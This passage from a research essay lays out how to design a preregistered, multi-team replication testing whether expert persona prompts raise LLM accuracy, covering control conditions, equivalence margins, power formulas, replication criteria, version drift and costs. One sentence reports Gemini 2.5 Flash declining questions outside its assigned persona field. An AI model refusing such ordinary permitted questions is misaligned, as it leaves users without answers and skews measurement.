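Researchers in a neighbouring field have at least been able to test for bias. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) applied two common tests to the same studies. A regression test found that effects were significantly related to study size (p = .018), but trim-and-fill found no missing studies. The researchers attributed the regression result to the small number of studies and the large differences between them, and judged the risk of bias to be low.

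A similar analysis of persona prompts would face extra difficulties. Many papers give no standard errors, and some measure accuracy while others report a judge's preference. Researchers also reuse benchmarks. Two papers that test a persona on GPQA Diamond use the same 198 questions, so if those questions happen to favor the persona, both papers can report a gain. A correction that treats the two results as independent would understate the uncertainty.

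Research on persona prompts has reported null results more openly than early priming research, which often presented failures as discoveries. Zheng and colleagues published their null result at a leading conference, stated it in the title, and have been widely cited. The null results from Vaugrante and colleagues and from the Wharton group also reached many readers. These cases show that null results can be published, but we don't know how many others remain unpublished.

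Now that expert personas are standard advice, journals may be as keen to publish a paper showing that they do harm as one showing that they help. Selection in both directions would distort the average effect less than selection in one, but it would exaggerate the disagreement between studies. If an expert persona had no effect, and journals published only significant results from tests with 198 questions, half of the published papers would report gains averaging about five points and half would report losses of the same size.

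## Designing a persona experiment that others can replicate

Selective reporting becomes much harder when researchers publish their plan before they run the experiment. The design below tests a common claim, that an expert persona raises accuracy on factual questions, and should be informative even if the persona has no effect. Its sizes and costs are illustrative.

### Fixing the claim

The claim does not specify which questions, models and personas it covers, so two teams could test it in different ways, get opposite results and both be right. A testable version must specify five things.

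| Part of the claim | Choice |
|---|---|
| Questions | Unpublished four-option questions on science, medicine, law and history, each with one correct answer |
| Models | Six named models, at least three of them with downloadable weights |
| Wordings | Single sentences that claim expertise in the question's field and give no other instructions |
| Main outcome | Share of answers that match the key, counting refusals and unreadable replies as wrong |
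| Smallest effect worth having | 1 percentage point |

The personas contain no instructions on how to work, because telling a model to double-check each step could help even without a claim of expertise. The models may write out their reasoning, since answering with only an option number could hide a benefit of the persona. A refusal counts as wrong because the user gets no answer.

The one-point threshold is a judgement, so researchers should explain why they chose it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* treats differences of under five points within a group of eight similar models as negligible, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. An expert persona takes almost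 no effort to add, so even one extra correct answer per hundred could be worth having, but few users would notice a smaller gain.

The questions must also leave room for improvement. For the professor study, O'Donnell and colleagues chose trivia questions that 40% to 70% of people in two earlier samples had answered correctly. Persona researchers can do the same with a pilot run, but they need a separate run for the baseline. If they keep the questions that a model happened to get wrong in the pilot and compare the persona's answers with those same wrong answers, any answer corrected by chance will look like a benefit of the persona.

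### Registering the plan

Researchers preregister a study by depositing their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan in a dated public registry before they collect data. Vaccaro's template for experiments on models requires the exact model identifiers and settings, the full text of every prompt, the rules for handling refused or malformed replies, and the main statistical test. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and commit to reporting every model and wording on their list. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds a plan for controlling false positives across many comparisons and a statement of the limits of the claims that the researchers will make.

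The scoring program belongs in the registration too. When Singh (2026, *Certifying Compressed Language Models*) changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's replies to grade-school mathematics problems, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A researcher free to choose that rule could create or erase any plausible persona effect. It also helps to make the answers easy to find, as Vaugrante and colleagues did by telling models to write the final answer after four hash signs.

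Some economists see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments need preregistration more, because researchers can easily try many versions and report only one. Even with disclosure rules, a researcher willing to lie could still run the whole experiment privately and register it afterwards.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register an experiment and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they can't have tried in advance. In one test, models read two days of a person's food diary and judged which day had fewer calories. They should have picked the second day about half the time, so the team counted any result of 53% or more as a false finding. Of 44 false findings, 32 disappeared when the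 team used the same prompt and settings on the next model.

That 73% is close to what chance alone would give. Only 44 of the 184 usable results crossed the threshold, so a result picked at random would have missed it 76% of the time. A false finding on one model therefore barely predicted the result on the next, as the method requires. However, every model read the same 100 pairs of diaries. A persona that scores well by luck on one set of questions may do so again on a similar model, so the new model should also receive new questions. A real persona effect might also be specific to older models. For these reasons, the next model is best used as a seventh test alongside the six named ones. The average wait for the next model was about two weeks in the period studied.

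Registrations can be very strict. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), registered that November, fixed even the graphics card and its driver, allowing one change to both before the first replication run. Under its rules, any recorded deviation made every claim merely descriptive, and a deviation did occur. For a persona study, reporting the deviation and repeating the analysis without the affected answers would usually be enough.

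### Controls that isolate expertise

Compared with a blank prompt, an expert persona adds text, gives the model an identity, describes it as skilled and names the right field. Each control in the table removes some of these features. The table's accuracy figures are invented.

| Condition | Example | What the matching expert adds | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | (nothing) | Text, identity, skill and field | 70.0 |
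| Neutral text | Here is the next question. | Identity, skill and field | 71.2 |
| Irrelevant name | You are Daniel Evans. | Skill and field | 71.3 |
| Mismatched expert | You are an expert in history. | The right field | 71.4 |
| Matching expert | You are an expert in chemistry. | | 71.5 |

A researcher who compared only against the blank prompt would credit expertise with a gain of 1.5 points. The neutral sentence produces 1.2 of those points, so most of the gain comes from adding any sentence at all. This mistake could easily happen, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found tasks on which even the worst of several irrelevant personas did better than using no persona.

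The neutral text should have as many tokens as the persona it is paired with. The names should vary, because any one name may affect the answers in its own way, and the researchers should check that the software doesn't insert a default identity into the blank prompt. When given a mismatched expert persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer questions outside its assigned field. Such refusals make the matching expert look good by comparison. Comparing the mismatched expert with the neutral text would reveal the problem.

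Four comparisons give four chances of a false gain. The researchers can keep the chance of any false claim at 5% by registering the order of the comparisons, testing each at the usual 5% level, and stopping at the first one that isn't significant. They compare the matching expert first against no persona, then against neutral text, then against the name, and finally against the mismatched expert.

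### Showing that an effect is negligible

If the matching expert does not significantly beat the blank prompt, the persona may be useless or the study may be too small. An equivalence test can tell these apart. The researcher starts from the assumption that the effect is at least one point in one direction or the other, and tries to reject both possibilities with two one-sided tests. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.)

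If the true effect is zero, the number of questions needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × share of answers that change / margin²

If 10% of answers change and the margin is 0.01, the two one-sided tests need (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 8,600 questions. The 1.645 sets the 5% error rate, and the 1.282 gives each test a 10% chance of failing, so both pass 80% of the time. Singh uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives about 6,200 questions. That would be correct for a single one-sided test, but the chance of passing both is only about 60%.

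With 8,600 questions the standard error is 0.34 points, and the possible results look like this:

| Measured effect (points) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | −0.5 to 0.9 | Less than one point either way |
| 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.2 | −0.1 to 1.3 | Inconclusive |
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.3 to 1.7 | A gain, but possibly below one point |
| 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1.3 to 2.7 | A gain of more than one point |

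A small real effect makes equivalence harder to show. If the persona truly adds half a point, this study has only a 42% chance of showing that the effect is below one point. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 25,000 questions.

Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data could exclude for each null result, but does not call those results equivalent, because anyone can find a margin that fits after the fact. Stating no margin seems to be common. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found no numerical margin set in advance for any of them.

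He also recommends reporting how many individual answers changed. In one of his experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of them. The equivalent for a persona study is to publish how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong.

### Sampling wordings as well as questions

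Those 8,600 questions would establish the effect of only one wording of the persona prompt. If effects vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average over 20 wordings has a standard error of 1.5/√20, or 0.34 points, from that variation alone. The equivalence test allows no more error than this, and adding questions would not reduce it.

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect while treating the questions, wordings and models as samples from larger populations. Let D be +1 if the persona corrects an answer, −1 if it spoils one and 0 if nothing changes. For question i, wording j and model k,

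Dᵢⱼₖ = β + aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ + eᵢⱼₖ

β is the average effect, which is the number the study is after. The next three terms are the amounts by which this question, this wording and this model depart from the average, and e is the remaining noise. If A, B, C and E are the variances of those four terms, then in a balanced design

SE² = A/Q + B/W + C/M + E/N

where Q, W and M are the numbers of questions, wordings and models, and N is the number of individual comparisons.

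We start with a single model and assume that 10% of answers change. As in the earlier example of repeated runs, we assume that lasting differences between questions contribute 0.04 to the variance and noise contributes 0.06. If each of 8,600 questions is asked with five wordings chosen at random from a set of 40, the standard error is 0.22 points from questions, 0.24 from wordings and 0.12 from noise. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a total of 0.34 points, just small enough for 80% power. The table compares this design with others that have the same power.

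| Margin (points) | Wordings | Wordings tried per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 20 | 5 | about 120,000 |
| ±1 | 40 | 1 | 16,500 |
| ±1 | 40 | 5 | 8,600 |
| ±1 | 100 | 5 | 5,500 |
| ±2 | 20 | 5 | 1,500 |

Generalizing to other models is harder. If effects vary between models with a standard deviation of one point, testing six models leaves a standard error of 0.41 points, which exceeds the whole allowance. The study would have about a 20% chance of demonstrating equivalence for models in general. The main claim should therefore be about the average effect across the six named models. The analysts then leave C/M out of the standard error and report each model's effect separately.

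The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample of all reasonable ones, but people chose them. It also assumes that a wording which helps one model helps the others equally. Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects on opinions were partly specific to each model, so the analysts should add a term for combinations of wording and model. The formula also treats questions as independent, which is wrong if several share a passage or a topic.

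In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommend a related method for benchmarks in general. It predicts the log odds of a correct answer, which suits right-or-wrong data better. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but relies on more assumptions. Researchers who use it should convert the result back into percentage points, because an increase of 0.1 in the log odds adds about two points for a model with 70% accuracy but only half a point for one with 95%.

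### Several teams and one protocol

In a registered replication report in psychology, each laboratory recruits new participants. In a persona study, each team should write new questions and persona sentences, because ten teams that send the same prompts to the same model would mostly be checking each other's code. If each of ten teams writes 860 questions and four persona sentences, the project gets its 8,600 questions and 40 wordings, and no single team's style dominates. Two teams can then run the full experiment with separately written code.

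Researchers who have reported gains should comment on the protocol before anyone collects data, as Dijksterhuis did for the professor study. Kong and colleagues, for instance, might object that a single sentence is weaker than their staged conversation. The teams could add the conversation as a separate condition or record the objection so that nobody later presents the result as a test of the staged version.

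Moderators should also be named during this consultation. Anyone who thinks personas help only with narrow specialisms, or only when the model writes out its reasoning, should state the expected difference in advance. The teams can test only a few of these ideas, because if a moderator splits the questions into halves, the difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect.

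O'Donnell and colleagues used a computer to assign people to conditions, and the lead researchers and the editor didn't see individual laboratories' results until data collection had ended. In a persona experiment, researchers can replace the names of the conditions with random codes until the analysts have decided everything they will exclude. When the scoring program can't read a reply, the person or LLM judge who scores it instead should see only the reply and the answer options. A script can delete openings such as "As a chemist", although the style may still reveal the persona.

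Ideally, a journal accepts the protocol before the teams run the experiment and publishes the results whatever they are, including the effect of each of the 40 wordings. The teams also need a rule for incomplete contributions. When 17 laboratories in the professor study recruited too few people, O'Donnell and colleagues decided, without looking at the data, to include those laboratories in a supplementary analysis.

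### When a replication counts as a failure

Suppose a study with 198 questions reports a significant gain of six points, and a replication finds a non-significant gain of one. *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (Simonsohn, 2013) argues that the replication counts as a failure only if it also shows that the effect is too small for the original study to have detected, because a small study often misses a real effect. *Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) develops this rule by comparing studies to telescopes. If an astronomer reports a planet and a larger telescope shows nothing there, the planet may still exist, but the original telescope was too small to have revealed it.

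By the convention Lakens (2015) describes, an effect is too small if the original study had only 33% power to detect it. That threshold is 1.52 standard errors. With 198 questions and 10% of answers changing, the standard error is 2.25 percentage points, so the threshold is 1.52 × 2.25, or 3.4 points. The replication has failed if its whole 90% confidence interval lies below 3.4 points.

| Questions in the replication | Measured gain (points) | 90% interval | Verdict |
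|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | −2.7 to 4.7 | Uninformative |
| 495 | 1 | −1.3 to 3.3 | Failed |
| 8,600 | 1 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Failed |

The replication uses 495 questions, following Simonsohn's rule of thumb of 2.5 times the original sample. Sample size here is the number of different questions, not the number of answers. If the true effect is zero, a replication of this size has about an 80% chance of clearly failing. Simonsohn advises against the more common method of choosing a sample large enough to detect the originally reported effect, because published effects tend to be too large. If original studies have 50% power, replications planned by the common method for 80% power have only about 51%.

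The last row of the table shows a limit of the small-telescopes rule. The replication counts as a failure, yet its interval excludes zero, so the persona helps a little. The rule tests whether the original study was good evidence. Readers need the one-point margin to decide whether the persona is worth using.

### Versions, outputs and unseen questions

Recording a model's name doesn't guarantee that others can test the same thing. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, repeatedly sent a company's model 100 identical requests to rank ten solutions, with randomness switched off. The full ranking matched in about 80% of cases, whether the repeats came on the same day or on different days. Models from four providers all showed this inconsistency, and nothing in the technical data returned with the answers predicted it. A full ranking is an unusually fragile measure,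 since a single swap means that two rankings no longer match. Agreement on the order of individual pairs was about 99%, and agreement on multiple-choice answers should be closer to that figure.

Researchers running a persona study should send the persona and baseline requests in random order over the same period, so that any change in the service affects both. They should also archive the exact files and software for the downloadable models so that these can be rerun later. Even then, the answers may not be identical. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own equipment, with software designed to give consistent answers, heavy traffic raised disagreement more than eightfold.

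Several recent standards cover this record-keeping. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls preregistration best practice. It also recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a reporting checklist for studies that test off-the-shelf models. Researchers often omit such details. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a review of one field, found that papers seldom gave the date of the experiment or included an open model as a baseline.

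The questions should stay private until the experiment is over, since a model may have memorised published ones. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has begun a programme that tests models on unpublished data, starting with models that process images and text. The teams can register a digital fingerprint of the question file to prove later that nobody altered it, and release the questions with the raw outputs when the experiment ends.

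Researchers also need separate questions for pilot work. The International Network's guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to tune prompts and the rest for the final test. That split would require at least 29,000 questions here. But the guide calls it a rule of thumb, and a study that fixes its wordings in advance has little to tune, so a few hundred pilot questions should be enough to check the scoring program and estimate how many answers change.

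### What the experiment costs

The full design has five conditions, six models and 8,600 questions. Each model answers every question five times in each condition, which makes 1.29 million answers. If each answer takes 300 tokens of input and 500 of output, at $1 and $5 per million tokens, the total cost is about $3,600. If the models reason at length and write 5,000 tokens per answer, the cost rises to about $33,000.

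Because good questions are expensive to write and check, the design tries five wordings on each question instead of one wording on twice as many questions. At $20 each, 8,600 questions would cost $172,000.

A pilot can reveal a mistake in the design before the full study runs. Zhu and Zhang registered standards of consistency that their model had no realistic chance of meeting, and they estimate that a pilot of about 2% of the study's size would have revealed this. For the persona study, 2% is about 26,000 answers. The registration can state how the pilot's results will change the design. For example, if 20% of answers change instead of 10%, the teams could double the number of questions or widen the margin.

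A single research group could choose the two-point margin, with 20 wordings and 1,500 questions. On the same assumptions, the questions would cost $30,000 and the answers about $630. That study could rule out gains as large as many reported for expert personas, but it usually couldn't establish whether a one-point gain exists.
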